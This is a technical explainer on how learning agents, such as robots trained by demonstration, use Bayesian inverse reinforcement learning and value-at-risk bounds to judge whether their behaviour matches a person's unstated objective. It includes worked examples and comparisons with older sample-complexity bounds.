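# How autonomous agents assess whether their learned behaviour matches the intended objective

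## What it means for an agent to check itself against an objective it cannot observe

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a delivery robot, a self-driving car or a language model that operates a computer. Programmers can give some agents their objective directly. In chess, for example, the rules determine whether a program has won, drawn or lost. Most useful work has no such rules, and nobody can write down in full what counts as clearing a table well or driving considerately. Engineers therefore have the agent learn the objective from people, who show it examples, correct it, choose between alternatives or tell it what they want. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early research agenda for this approach, attributes the difficulty to the objective being available only indirectly, through the user's intentions.

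Even after training, an agent cannot observe the intended objective, which is what the people who train or instruct it want it to achieve, whether or not they have stated it. It has to assess its behaviour using only the evidence those people gave it. Research on self-assessment studies how well the agent can use that evidence to estimate how far its behaviour falls short and whether it has had enough teaching. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) gives the example of a hospital robot that has learned from an expert's demonstrations to help patients out of bed. Before letting the robot near a patient, the hospital would want an upper limit on how much worse the robot does than the best possible behaviour by the expert's own standard. If that limit were too high, the robot could ask for more demonstrations.

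### One robot, three questions

Suppose a wheeled robot carries parcels from a garden gate to the front door. A bed of gravel lies between them, and a paved path runs around it. The robot crosses the gravel on every trip and never slips or drops anything. Its owner wanted it to keep off the gravel but never said so.

This robot has *competence*, the ability to carry out the task as it has learned it. If it predicted before setting out that it would reach the door upright, it would be right. But it lacks a *match with the intended objective*. More driving trials would not expose the fault, because every crossing counts as a success at the task the robot has learned.

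Another question is the *adequacy of the feedback*, meaning whether the owner's teaching contained enough information for the robot to work out that gravel mattered. If the owner gave every demonstration on a patio, the demonstrations contained no information about gravel. The robot could in principle notice that gap, even though it could not notice the mismatch itself.

A robot can also understand the task correctly but fail at it because it is clumsy. Another may guess the task correctly from a single example, by luck, and still have no good reason to be confident in its guess.

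*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a less artificial case, in which a person teaches a robot arm to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and passes a laptop at varying distances. After training, the robot holds the cup level but carries it nearer to the laptop than the person would like. With only the demonstrations to go on, it has no way of knowing whether the person didn't care about that distance or cared and failed to show it. The paper's mathematical model of the teacher explains why. For each aspect of the task, the probability of a demonstration depends on how much that aspect matters to the person multiplied by how consistently the person attended to it while demonstrating. If the product is near zero, the robot cannot tell which of the two is small.

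Adequacy is the question an agent can make some progress on by itself, because it concerns evidence the agent has. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024) define it precisely for robots in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and much of the work on the subject uses the same or similar terms.

### States, policies and rewards

A *state*, $s$, describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot is and what lies under its wheels. An *action*, $a$, is something the agent can do there. A *policy*, $\pi$, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, sometimes partly at random. A *reward function*, $R$, describes an objective numerically by giving each state $s$ a score, $R(s)$, for how good it is. Many of the methods compute this score as a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable aspects of a state such as "on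 gravel" or "distance to the laptop". This gives $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the features and $w$ the weights.

The *return* of a run is the total reward collected along the way, usually with later rewards counting for less. $V_R^{\pi}$ stands for the return that policy $\pi$ earns on average under reward function $R$, and $V_R^{*}$ for the highest average return that any policy could earn under it. The gap between them is the *regret* of the policy under that reward function:

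$$\text{regret}(\pi, R) = V_R^{*} - V_R^{\pi}$$

A *demonstration* is an example of the desired behaviour, recorded as states and the actions a person took in them. The set of all demonstrations so far is $D$. $R^{*}$ is the reward function that describes the intended objective. In this field, "regret" without qualification means $\text{regret}(\pi, R^{*})$, the amount by which the agent falls short of what its teacher wanted.

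The notation $R^{*}$ assumes that there is one true reward function, and not everyone accepts this. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) notes that a person and a robot may have different models of how the world works and what the robot can do. People use their own model to form expectations about the robot's behaviour, while the robot plans with its own. The paper shows that there may then be no single reward function that produces the expected behaviour in both models, in which case it no longer makes sense to speak of one "true" reward.

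Parts of the task description other than the reward can also be wrong. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) treats "user intent alignment" as a separate component of a machine's self-confidence. It compares the states, the actions, the model of each action's effects and the reward with the user's mental model of the task. The question reduces to whether the reward is right only if the first three are complete. A delivery robot whose states record slope and bumps but not surface type could not represent its owner's preference about gravel, whatever weights it learned. The paper acknowledges that there is no straightforward way to assess whether a task description contains everything necessary. Most methods for computing regret assume that it does.

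### What "without external labels" means

Self-assessing agents are often described as working without external labels, which means in part that they never observe $R^{*}$. A robot may see a person steer round a flower bed, but it receives no number for how bad going through it would have been. Trinh and colleagues point out that the robot therefore cannot calculate the true regret.

The agent also has nobody to mark its finished work. In ordinary machine learning, engineers set aside examples with known answers and count the model's errors on them. Robotics researchers often do something similar. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) compares a learned driving policy's path with one a person demonstrated, and reports the Hausdorff distance, roughly the largest gap between the two. In simulation, it makes this comparison in environments the robot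 has not seen before, which is a fair test of learning. But the test requires a new human path each time, and a robot alone in a new garden does not have one.

A guarantee that learning will eventually succeed is not enough either. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a robot both pursue a reward that only the human knows. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) observe in *Value Alignment Verification* that work of this kind aims for the robot's values to converge on the human's eventually, but provides no way to check whether they have done so yet.

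The agent still depends on people, because without their demonstrations, which are a form of human feedback, it would have nothing to reason from. It also needs an assumption about how a person's actions relate to what the person wants, for example that people usually, though not always, choose the better action. In the user study by Trinh and colleagues, eleven participants gave demonstrations one at a time until the robot declared that it had enough. They then saw the learned policy for the first time and rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched their intention. The robot's self-assessment used the demonstrations but not the ratings, which the researchers collected to find out how accurate the self-assessment was.

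### Why a single best guess cannot be the yardstick

An agent cannot check whether its behaviour matches the intended objective by estimating the reward function from the demonstrations and scoring itself against that estimate, even if the estimate is good.

Call the estimate $\hat{R}$. The agent plans by finding the policy $\hat{\pi}$ that earns the highest return under $\hat{R}$, so $V_{\hat{R}}^{\hat{\pi}} = V_{\hat{R}}^{*}$. Put that into the definition of regret:

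$$\text{regret}(\hat{\pi}, \hat{R}) = V_{\hat{R}}^{*} - V_{\hat{R}}^{\hat{\pi}} = 0$$

The result is zero for every possible $\hat{R}$, and $R^{*}$ appears nowhere in the calculation. The agent would get the same perfect score after a hundred demonstrations, one, or none. Brown and colleagues mention an extreme case for a different purpose: if the reward function is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal under it. A robot with that estimate would calculate zero regret even if it drove into a pond.

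Some invented numbers for the gravel robot show how large the hidden error can be. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps, 6 of them on gravel, and the paved route takes 16. The robot loses 1 point for each step and a further $g$ points for each step on gravel, where $g$ depends on how much the owner minds. The robot's best guess is $g = 0$, which gives the direct route a score of −10 and the paved one −16, so it takes the direct route and estimates its regret as zero. If the owner's real penalty is $g = 5$, the direct route scores −40, and the robot's actual regret is 24 points even though its estimate is still zero.

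Now suppose the robot assigns a probability of 70% to $g = 0$ and 30% to $g = 5$. It can calculate the regret of each plan under both values. Crossing the gravel has no regret if the owner does not mind and 24 points if the owner does, for an average of 7.2. Going round has 6 points of regret in the first case and none in the second, for an average of 4.2. The robot still does not know what the owner wants, but it can now use expected regret to detect that a plan may be a poor one, and it can work out that one demonstration near the gravel would be useful.

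Averaging the possibilities into one compromise reward does not have this effect. The average penalty is 1.5, and under that penalty the paved route is best and again has zero regret. The robot has changed its route but still has no measure of how wrong it may be. Such a measure requires the spread of possibilities, and the standard way to get it is Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which uses the demonstrations to assign probabilities to many reward functions.

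Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) note in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that real-world applications of reward learning, including route planning in Google Maps and driving in heavy traffic, generally learn only a point estimate of the reward function. They see this as a concern because any real set of demonstrations is limited, and because several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well even when demonstrations are unlimited. They also connect the Bayesian approach to computer scientist Stuart Russell's principle that a machine should begin uncertain about what people prefer.

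One of their illustrations resembles the gravel garden. In a small grid, the reward of every tile is known except one. The learner's starting belief about that tile's reward has a mildly negative average and a very wide spread. A policy based only on the average reward cuts through the unknown tile, while a risk-averse policy goes round it.

An agent that uses its uncertainty properly still judges its behaviour against the evidence it has, so a low score may mean only that the evidence is thin. A larger experiment in the same paper illustrates this. Bajgar and colleagues generated 100 random grids of 64 tiles and gave the learner five short demonstrations in each, covering at most 25 tiles. They scaled returns so that random behaviour scores 0 and the best behaviour under the true reward scores 100. When they evaluated that best policy under the learner's probabilities over rewards, it averaged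 only 64, because it did not try to avoid tiles the learner knew nothing about. A policy that the learner planned for its own average reward scored 112 on the same measure, although it earned only 75 under the true reward.

### Why a person often cannot settle it by looking

The owner of the gravel robot can tell whether it behaves as intended by watching one trip, because the garden is small and the fault shows on every run. But Trinh and colleagues argue that people generally find it hard to inspect a policy or a learned reward function and determine whether it fits their intent. This is part of their case for having the robot assess itself.

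A policy prescribes behaviour in every state, but an observer sees only a sample of that behaviour. Brown and colleagues define a robot as aligned when its policy is optimal under the human's reward function, or within a set margin of optimal from every state. They show that a tester who can only ask a black-box policy for its action in chosen states can never verify exact alignment. Even a correct action in one state doesn't settle how the policy behaves there, because a policy that involves chance may act differently the next time.

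Infinitely many reward functions lead to the same best behaviour. Doubling every reward, for example, does not change what the agent should do. A difference between the agent's rewards and the ones a person had in mind therefore does not by itself show a fault. It is also not enough to check that the person's preferred behaviour is optimal under the agent's reward function, because worse behaviour may be equally optimal. If every reward is zero, all behaviour is optimal.

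People also have to imagine what a reward function will lead to, using their own idea of the robot. According to *Expectation Alignment*, someone will accept a reward function if every policy they believe it could produce meets their expectations. But they may underestimate what the robot can do or overlook a route it will find. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) found no comprehensive method for checking whether a person has understood a reward function, only scattered attempts such as having people predict the agent's next action.

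Inspection can succeed under favourable conditions. Brown and colleagues prove that a short set of well-chosen questions can verify exact alignment if the robot acts optimally for its own reward function and that function uses the same features as the human's. In one small grid world with water to avoid, it is enough to ask the robot which path it prefers in each of two pairs. The proof assumes the human can write down their own reward function, which people who teach by demonstration usually cannot do. The researchers also built approximate tests for a simulated driving task from preferences alone. The best of these classified every robot correctly using preferences from a simulated human, but a pilot with real people's preferences produced a test that was right 72% of the time.

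## From demonstrations to a bound on regret

The gravel robot could compare its two plans because it had probabilities for the owner's penalty. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning produces such probabilities from demonstrations. The robot can then calculate its regret under each reward function that is still plausible and find a bound that its regret probably does not exceed.

### How an action becomes evidence about rewards

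Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high return. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), were the first to treat this problem in Bayesian terms, so that the result is a probability for every candidate reward function. They use Bayes' rule:

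$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\,P(R)$$

The prior, $P(R)$, is the probability the robot gives to $R$ before it sees any demonstrations. The likelihood, $P(D \mid R)$, is the probability that a person whose objective was $R$ would have produced these demonstrations. The posterior, $P(R \mid D)$, is the probability the robot gives to $R$ after seeing them. The symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to". The robot multiplies the likelihood by the prior for every candidate $R$, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

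To compute the likelihood, the robot needs a model of how people choose actions. The usual one compares *Q-values*. The Q-value $Q_R^{*}(s,a)$ is the average return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on, under reward function $R$. The *softmax* model turns Q-values into probabilities:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_R^{*}(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q_R^{*}(s,b)}}$$

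The sum runs over every action $b$ available in the state. The parameter $\beta$ describes how reliably the person picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. For a given $\beta$, the odds of choosing one action over another depend only on the difference in their Q-values. When choosing between two actions with $\beta = 1$, the person picks the better one 73% of the time if it is 1 point better, and 99.8% of the time if it is 6 points better. The model therefore predicts frequent small mistakes and very few large ones. Trinh and colleagues note that economists and psychologists use the same model, under the name Boltzmann rationality.

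The likelihood of a set of demonstrations is the product of these probabilities over all the recorded pairs of state and action. Ramachandran and Amir justify the multiplication by assuming that the person is trying to collect as much reward as possible, not experimenting to learn about the surroundings, and that their way of choosing stays the same throughout, whatever they did or saw earlier. Each pair then counts as a separate piece of evidence, so the robot can learn from an incomplete demonstration, or even from unconnected pairs. The calculation still works if the person occasionally chooses a poor action, though the evidence is weaker.

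The prior can encode knowledge about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior concentrated near zero reward when most states are probably irrelevant, and one with peaks at both ends of the reward scale when a few states are goals and the rest are not. For adventure games, they used a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states, reasoning that whether a door is locked stops mattering once the player has the treasure. Brown and Niekum use a uniform prior, which gives all rewards equal weight, as do Trinh and colleagues.

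### Rewards that demonstrations cannot tell apart

The same behaviour can be optimal under infinitely many reward functions, so the posterior usually stays spread over many of them. In a small example from Ramachandran and Amir, an expert keeps returning to one state. The expert's action there leads back to the same state 40% of the time and to each of two other states 30% of the time. The expert may value that state for itself, or may be using it to reach one of the others.

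Some of this ambiguity would survive any number of demonstrations. Suppose the gravel robot's reward function also added 5 points for stepping onto the gravel and subtracted 5 for stepping off. The two changes would cancel on every crossing, so each complete route would keep its old total. This is a case of *potential shaping*, which gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay (the gravel example ignores it). Along a run, the added terms cancel, leaving only the number for the starting state.

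*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that potential shaping and multiplying the reward by a positive number correspond exactly to affine changes in the return (multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) also allows the rewards for moves the agent can never reach to take any value, because they never enter a return.

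Under the softmax model, shaping changes the Q-values of all the actions in a state by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the likelihood of the demonstrations. It doesn't affect regret either, because the best policy and the robot's policy start from the same states, so shaping changes their expected returns by the same constant. The robot therefore doesn't need to know how the reward was shaped to bound its regret.

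Gaps in the teaching are more serious. If every demonstration took place on a patio, the demonstrations are equally likely whether gravel carries a heavy penalty or none. The posterior therefore includes both possibilities, and the robot's regret for crossing gravel differs greatly between them. The method can detect an inadequate set of demonstrations because it preserves this spread.

Doubling every reward doesn't change the best behaviour but doubles the regret, so a limit of "5 points" is meaningless unless the rewards have a fixed scale. Brown and Niekum fix it by requiring the absolute values of the feature weights to add up to 1, written $\lVert w \rVert_1 = 1$. Trinh and colleagues instead require their squares to add up to 1. Either rule also excludes the reward function that is zero everywhere. Fixing the scale also gives $\beta$ a definite meaning, because the likelihood depends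 only on $\beta$ multiplied by the Q-values. Without a fixed scale, doubling all the rewards and halving $\beta$ would give the same probabilities.

### Drawing reward functions from the posterior

With a short list of candidates, a robot can calculate the posterior directly. Feature weights can take any value within their limits, however, and rescaling the products would then mean adding them up over a continuous space. Markov chain Monte Carlo, usually shortened to MCMC, avoids that sum by taking a random walk through the possible reward functions. *PolicyWalk*, the version that Ramachandran and Amir designed, works roughly as follows:

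1. Start from a random reward function $R$ and find the best policy for it.
2. Pick a neighbour $R'$ that differs slightly from $R$.
3. Divide $P(D \mid R')P(R')$ by $P(D \mid R)P(R)$.
4. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to $R'$. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay.
5. Record the current reward function and go back to step 2.

The unknown rescaling factor is the same for $R$ and $R'$, so it cancels in step 3. After enough steps, the walk spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability, and the recorded reward functions serve as samples.

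Step 3 is expensive because the Q-values for $R'$ depend on the best policy for $R'$. PolicyWalk carries the old policy along and repairs it only when another action has become better somewhere, which usually takes little work. Brown and Niekum still list the repeated planning among the main drawbacks of their approach. The later *ValueWalk* algorithm, from *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), takes its walk through Q-values instead. The saving comes from an equation that gives the reward once the Q-values are known:

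$$R(s,a) = Q^{*}(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a')\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{s'}$ is the average over possible next states. Computing rewards from Q-values is a one-line calculation, while computing Q-values from rewards requires solving a planning problem.

Establishing how many steps are enough is harder. For a uniform prior, Ramachandran and Amir prove that the number grows only with the square of the number of states $N$, provided no reward is larger than roughly $1/N$. They consider this condition harmless, since shrinking all the rewards doesn't change the best policy. But it also makes the person's choices look more random unless $\beta$ rises to compensate, and with a larger $\beta$ the proof's limit on the number of steps grows exponentially with $N$. The proof also treats the softmax denominator as a constant, although it changes with the reward function.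 The result therefore covers less than Trinh and colleagues suggest when they cite it as a guarantee of rapid convergence. In practice, statisticians run several walks from different starting points and check that they agree.

Bajgar and colleagues tested the resulting posteriors on their 100 random grids. For each tile, they took the range that should contain the true reward with 90% probability and counted how often it did. ValueWalk's ranges contained the true reward for 89% of tiles, and the ranges from their own method did for 90%. Their method uses variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior instead of sampling from it, and it scales to larger problems. An older variational method, which keeps only a single estimate of the Q-values, produced ranges that contained the true reward for just 52% of tiles. A regret bound based on such an overconfident posterior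 would tend to be too low. The simulated expert in these grids followed the softmax model, so the good results were obtained with a correct model of the demonstrator.

### From sampled rewards to a level of regret

For each sampled reward function $R_i$, the robot computes the regret of its policy, $\text{regret}(\pi, R_i)$, which Brown and Niekum call the *expected value difference*, or EVD. The calculation works for any policy $\pi$, even one written by hand. Trinh and colleagues test the policy that is best for the most probable reward function. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the policy that is best for the average reward function, which they prove has the lowest expected regret under the posterior. The average reward function is therefore a good basis for choosing a policy, but the robot needs the whole collection of EVDs to judge that policy.

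Even with normalised weights, a regret of 0.4 points is difficult to interpret. Trinh and colleagues therefore divide by the regret of a policy that picks every action at random:

$$\text{nEVD}(\pi, R) = \frac{V_R^{*} - V_R^{\pi}}{V_R^{*} - V_R^{\text{rand}}}$$

A score of 0 means the policy is optimal, 1 means it is no better than acting at random, and anything above 1 means it is worse than random. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number does not change the score, because it scales the numerator and denominator equally. A person can therefore ask for regret of at most 10% of the regret from acting at random, without knowing the reward units.

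The collection of regrets still has to become one number. *Value-at-risk*, a measure from finance, is the level that a quantity stays at or below with a chosen probability $\alpha$:

$$\nu_\alpha(Z) = \inf\{z : P(Z \le z) \ge \alpha\}$$

The symbol $\inf$ denotes the smallest value that meets the condition. If the 95% value-at-risk of normalised regret is 0.2, then under the posterior the regret has at least a 95% probability of being 0.2 or less. A robot can stop asking for demonstrations once the value-at-risk falls below a limit its user has set.

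### Two routes, worked in full

A robot has to learn which of two routes a person wants it to take. The long route carries a penalty of 6 points and the short one a penalty of $2 + r$, where $r$ depends on how much the person dislikes something along the way. The robot considers three values, $r = 1$, $3$ or $10$, and gives each a prior probability of one third. The person demonstrates the long route, and the robot copies it.

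Costs are negative rewards, so the Q-values are $-6$ for the long route and $-(2+r)$ for the short one. With $\beta = 1$, the softmax model gives

$$P(\text{long} \mid r) = \frac{e^{-6}}{e^{-6} + e^{-(2+r)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{4-r}}$$

The random policy takes each route half the time. The remaining quantities follow from the costs:

| $r$ | Cost of short route | Cost of long route | Probability of demonstrating the long route | Regret of long route | Regret of random policy | Normalised regret of long route |
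|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.047 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 0.269 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 12 | 6 | 0.998 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Because the prior is equal for all three values, the posterior after one demonstration is each probability in the fourth column divided by their sum, 1.314. For $r = 10$ this gives 0.998 / 1.314 = 0.759. A second demonstration of the long route multiplies in the same probabilities again, and a third does so once more:

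| Demonstrations | Posterior on $r=1$ | Posterior on $r=3$ | Posterior on $r=10$ | Average normalised regret | 95% value-at-risk of normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 | 0.205 | 0.759 | 0.48 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.068 | 0.930 | 0.14 | 2 |
| 3 | less than 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.981 | 0.04 | 0 |

The robot follows the same policy throughout, and only its grounds for confidence change. After two demonstrations the probability of zero regret is 93%, just short of 95%, so the value-at-risk is still 2. The third demonstration raises the probability above 95%, and the value-at-risk drops straight to 0 because no value between 0 and 2 is possible here.

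After the third demonstration, there is still a 1.9% probability that the robot has chosen the worse route, even though the value-at-risk is 0. Value-at-risk ignores how bad that outcome would be. *Conditional value-at-risk*, the average regret over the worst 5% of the probability, takes it into account and is still about 0.77. Brown and Niekum chose plain value-at-risk because it is familiar and easy to compute, and they mention the conditional version as a possible replacement.

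Normalisation also hides the size of the loss. Choosing the long route loses the person 3 points if $r = 1$ and 1 point if $r = 3$, yet the normalised regret is 2 in both cases. With two options, the worse one always has a normalised regret of 2, even if it is worse by a hundredth of a point. In raw points, the 95% value-at-risk after one demonstration would be 1, because the posterior probability of a regret of 1 or less is 0.964.

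The number of demonstrations needed also depends heavily on $\beta$. Setting $\beta$ to 5 means the robot treats the person as much more reliable. The probability of demonstrating the long route when $r = 3$ then falls from 0.269 to 0.007, and a single demonstration raises the posterior on $r = 10$ to 0.993 and brings the value-at-risk to 0. The person's behaviour is the same in both cases, so a robot with the wrong $\beta$ can become confident much too early or too late.

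The example counts three identical demonstrations as three separate pieces of evidence, in line with the softmax model. Brown and Niekum, however, removed duplicates because they found that some state-action pairs occurred far more often than others in their demonstrations, which could distort the likelihood. Under their rule, the second and third demonstrations would add nothing and the value-at-risk would stay at 2. Counting repeats makes more sense if the person decides afresh each time than if they chose once and then followed a habit.

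### Allowing for a limited number of samples

With three candidates, the robot can calculate the value-at-risk directly from the posterior. With MCMC, it has only sampled reward functions and must estimate the value-at-risk from their regrets. The 95th smallest of 100 sampled regrets is an obvious estimate of the 95% quantile (the value-at-risk at $\alpha = 0.95$), but with independent samples it falls below the true quantile about 62% of the time, which is too often for an upper limit.

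A safer choice comes from counting. Sort the $N$ regrets so that $Y_1$ is the smallest and $Y_N$ the largest, and let $\nu$ be the true quantile. Assume that the samples are independent and that ties are negligible. Each sample then falls below $\nu$ with probability $\alpha$, as if someone had tossed a biased coin for it. $Y_j$ is at or above $\nu$ exactly when no more than $j-1$ samples fall below it. The binomial distribution gives the probability of that:

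$$P(\nu \le Y_j) = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \binom{N}{i} \alpha^{i} (1-\alpha)^{N-i}$$

The robot uses the smallest $j$ for which this probability reaches the required confidence. With $N = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.95$, the probability is 0.882 for $j = 98$ and 0.963 for $j = 99$, so for 95% confidence the robot should report the 99th smallest regret.

The published formulas for the position are easy to misread. Trinh and colleagues use the inverse of the binomial distribution, which gives 98 in this case. That is correct if the list starts at position 0, as in many programming languages, because position 98 then holds the 99th value. Someone who counts from 1 would take the 98th value and have 88% confidence instead of 95%. The algorithm in the paper's appendix uses a normal approximation from Brown and Niekum and gives 99.

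If there are too few samples, even the largest regret is not a safe limit. All $N$ samples fall below the true 95% quantile with probability $0.95^N$, which first drops to 5% or less at $N = 59$, so a 95% confidence bound on that quantile needs at least 59 samples. For the 99% quantile, the minimum is 299. The OpenTURNS statistics library's documentation page *Estimation of a quantile by Wilks’ method* gives the same minimum of 59 and tabulates positions for larger samples. With 991 samples, the bound is the 953rd smallest value, not far above the simple estimate at the 942nd. According to *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools*, the technique has become popular in the nuclear industry, partly because it is simple and fits established regulation.

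The phrase "a 95% bound on the 95% value-at-risk" contains two different probabilities. The one in "95% value-at-risk" describes the robot's uncertainty about what the person wants, which only more demonstrations or other evidence from people can reduce. The one in "95% bound" covers the error from using a limited number of posterior samples, which the user can make as small as they like with more computing.

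MCMC samples are not independent, because each step of the walk starts from the one before. *Effective sample size* measures the loss. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Methods for Parameter Estimation* (2021) defines it for a walk of $T$ steps as

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{T}{1 + 2\sum_{\tau=1}^{\infty} \rho(\tau)}$$

where $\rho(\tau)$ is the correlation between samples $\tau$ steps apart. Suppose neighbouring samples have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step. The sum is then 9, and 19 correlated samples are worth one independent sample. Matching 59 independent samples would take about 1,100 steps.

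This formula applies to estimates of an average, so it is only a guide for quantiles. *Effective sample size*, a section of the manual for the widely used Bayesian program Stan, confirms that correlation also makes quantile estimates less certain. In an example from *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation of Quantiles* (2012), the estimate of a median, the easiest quantile to estimate in most problems, is unstable until about 4,700 steps. Brown and Niekum ran 10,000 steps for each grid, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th after that, leaving 495 samples. This spacing reduces the correlation between samples, but the binomial formula is exact only if no correlation remains.

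### How tight and how reliable the bound is

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random nine-by-nine grids. Each cell had one of eight types of terrain, and the robot did not know the reward for each type. It moved in its chosen direction 70% of the time and slipped sideways otherwise. For each grid, they drew the true reward weights at random, so they could calculate the robot's actual regret and compare it with the bound. The demonstrations were optimal runs of 100 steps.

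For the main comparison, the robot learned its policy with an existing method, the Projection algorithm of Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. After one demonstration, the 95% value-at-risk bound averaged 0.94. It fell to 0.25 after five and 0.13 after nine. The bound was at or above the true regret in 98% of cases. The 99% version was slightly higher, at 1.14 after one demonstration, and never fell below the true regret. (The paper's text describes these averages as the amount by which the bound exceeded the true regret, in which case the bounds themselves were a little higher.)

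An older bound by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire gave 142.59 after one demonstration and 47.53 after nine. These values are too large to be useful, because no policy in these grids can have a regret above 10. The absolute weights add up to 1, so the rewards of two cells can differ by at most 1, and with a discount factor of 0.9 such differences add up to at most 10 over a whole run. At the rate the older bound shrinks, it would take about 200 demonstrations to get below 10, and Brown and Niekum calculate that it would take 23,146 to reach 0.94. The formula printed in their appendix gives about 102 for one demonstration, not 142.59, but that is still about ten times the maximum possible regret.

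They also tested the bound on deliberately damaged policies. Starting from the best policy for the true reward, they changed the action to a wrong one in up to 64 of the 81 cells. With nine demonstrations, the bounds were still correct more than 95% of the time. With one demonstration, all but the 99% version became less accurate as the policies got worse. This matters when a robot checks a policy it did not learn from the demonstrations.

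All of these grids matched the method's assumptions. The true weights came from the same uniform distribution that the robot used as its prior, and the demonstrator acted optimally while the robot assumed near-perfect choices. A 95% posterior bound should therefore hold about 95% of the time, and the allowance for limited samples should raise that slightly. The 98% result is good evidence that the computation works, but it gives little indication of whether the bound would hold for people who don't fit those assumptions.

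Trinh and colleagues repeated the check with normalised regret in smaller grids, which had 25 cells and four features. Each demonstration was one action in one cell. The bounds were high after one or two demonstrations, as they should be, and fell close to zero within five or six. They were correct in almost every grid.

### Ranking three ways of driving

An agent can also use a bound to choose between existing policies. Brown and Niekum built a driving simulator in which a car moves faster than the traffic around it and must change lanes to avoid collisions. They gave the system one 100-step demonstration, in which the car changed lanes at random but never hit another car or left the road. The system then had to rank three policies. They compared the value-at-risk bound with a simpler worst-case bound based on *feature counts*, the discounted totals of how often a policy encounters each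 feature.

| Policy | Average collisions | 95% value-at-risk bound | Feature-count bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids other cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The value-at-risk bound ranked the policies correctly, but the feature-count bound rated the safe driver worst. The feature-count bound assumes that the person cares only about the feature whose count differs most between the policy and the demonstration. The safe policy spent most of its time in the right lane, which the demonstrator did not, and collisions were too rare to outweigh that difference. The value-at-risk bound used the demonstrator's choices as evidence of what they cared about. Someone who changes lanes at random but always avoids other cars probably cares about collisions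 and not about lanes.

However, the bound for a driver who ignores other cars was only 0.24 higher than the bound for one who avoids them, so a user who accepted every policy with a bound below 1.1 would have accepted both. After one demonstration, the bounds were more useful for comparing policies than for deciding whether any of them was safe enough.

Brown and Niekum then used the bound to improve a policy. In a small grid, one demonstration showed that red cells were less desirable than white ones but not by how much. The most probable reward function made red only slightly worse, and the policy based on it crossed red cells. The researchers changed this policy one cell at a time, always making the change that most reduced the 99% value-at-risk. The final policy avoided red cells, though the detour may have been unnecessary.

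### Why older bounds need so many demonstrations

The older bounds rely on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to be from its true value. Abbeel and Ng used it to work out how many demonstrations a robot needs to estimate the demonstrator's feature counts accurately. If the robot's own counts are close enough to the demonstrator's, its return must be close too, whatever the weights are. For $k$ features, a permitted loss of $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability of $\delta$, they require

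$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations. Syed and Schapire's version replaces $2k$ in the numerator with 18. In both, halving the permitted loss quadruples the number of demonstrations. Trinh and colleagues calculated what the two formulas would require in their grids:

| Permitted regret | Demonstrations by Syed and Schapire's formula | Demonstrations by Abbeel and Ng's formula |
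|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,654,126 | 1,624,056 |
| 0.2 | 913,532 | 406,014 |
| 0.3 | 406,014 | 180,451 |
| 0.4 | 228,383 | 101,504 |
| 0.5 | 146,166 | 64,963 |

Syed and Schapire's result is tighter than Abbeel and Ng's only when there are more than nine features, though Brown and Niekum describe it as the tighter of the two. The counts in the table are for four features, so Abbeel and Ng's formula requires fewer demonstrations.

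The comparison with the Bayesian method is not quite like for like, because the table labels the permitted regret as normalised, but its numbers match the formulas only if one enters 0.1, 0.2 and so on as raw differences in return. If random behaviour were 5 points worse than the best policy, a normalised regret of 0.1 would equal 0.5 raw points, and Abbeel and Ng's requirement would drop from about 1.6 million demonstrations to about 65,000. That is still thousands of times more than the handful after which Trinh and colleagues' bound approached zero.

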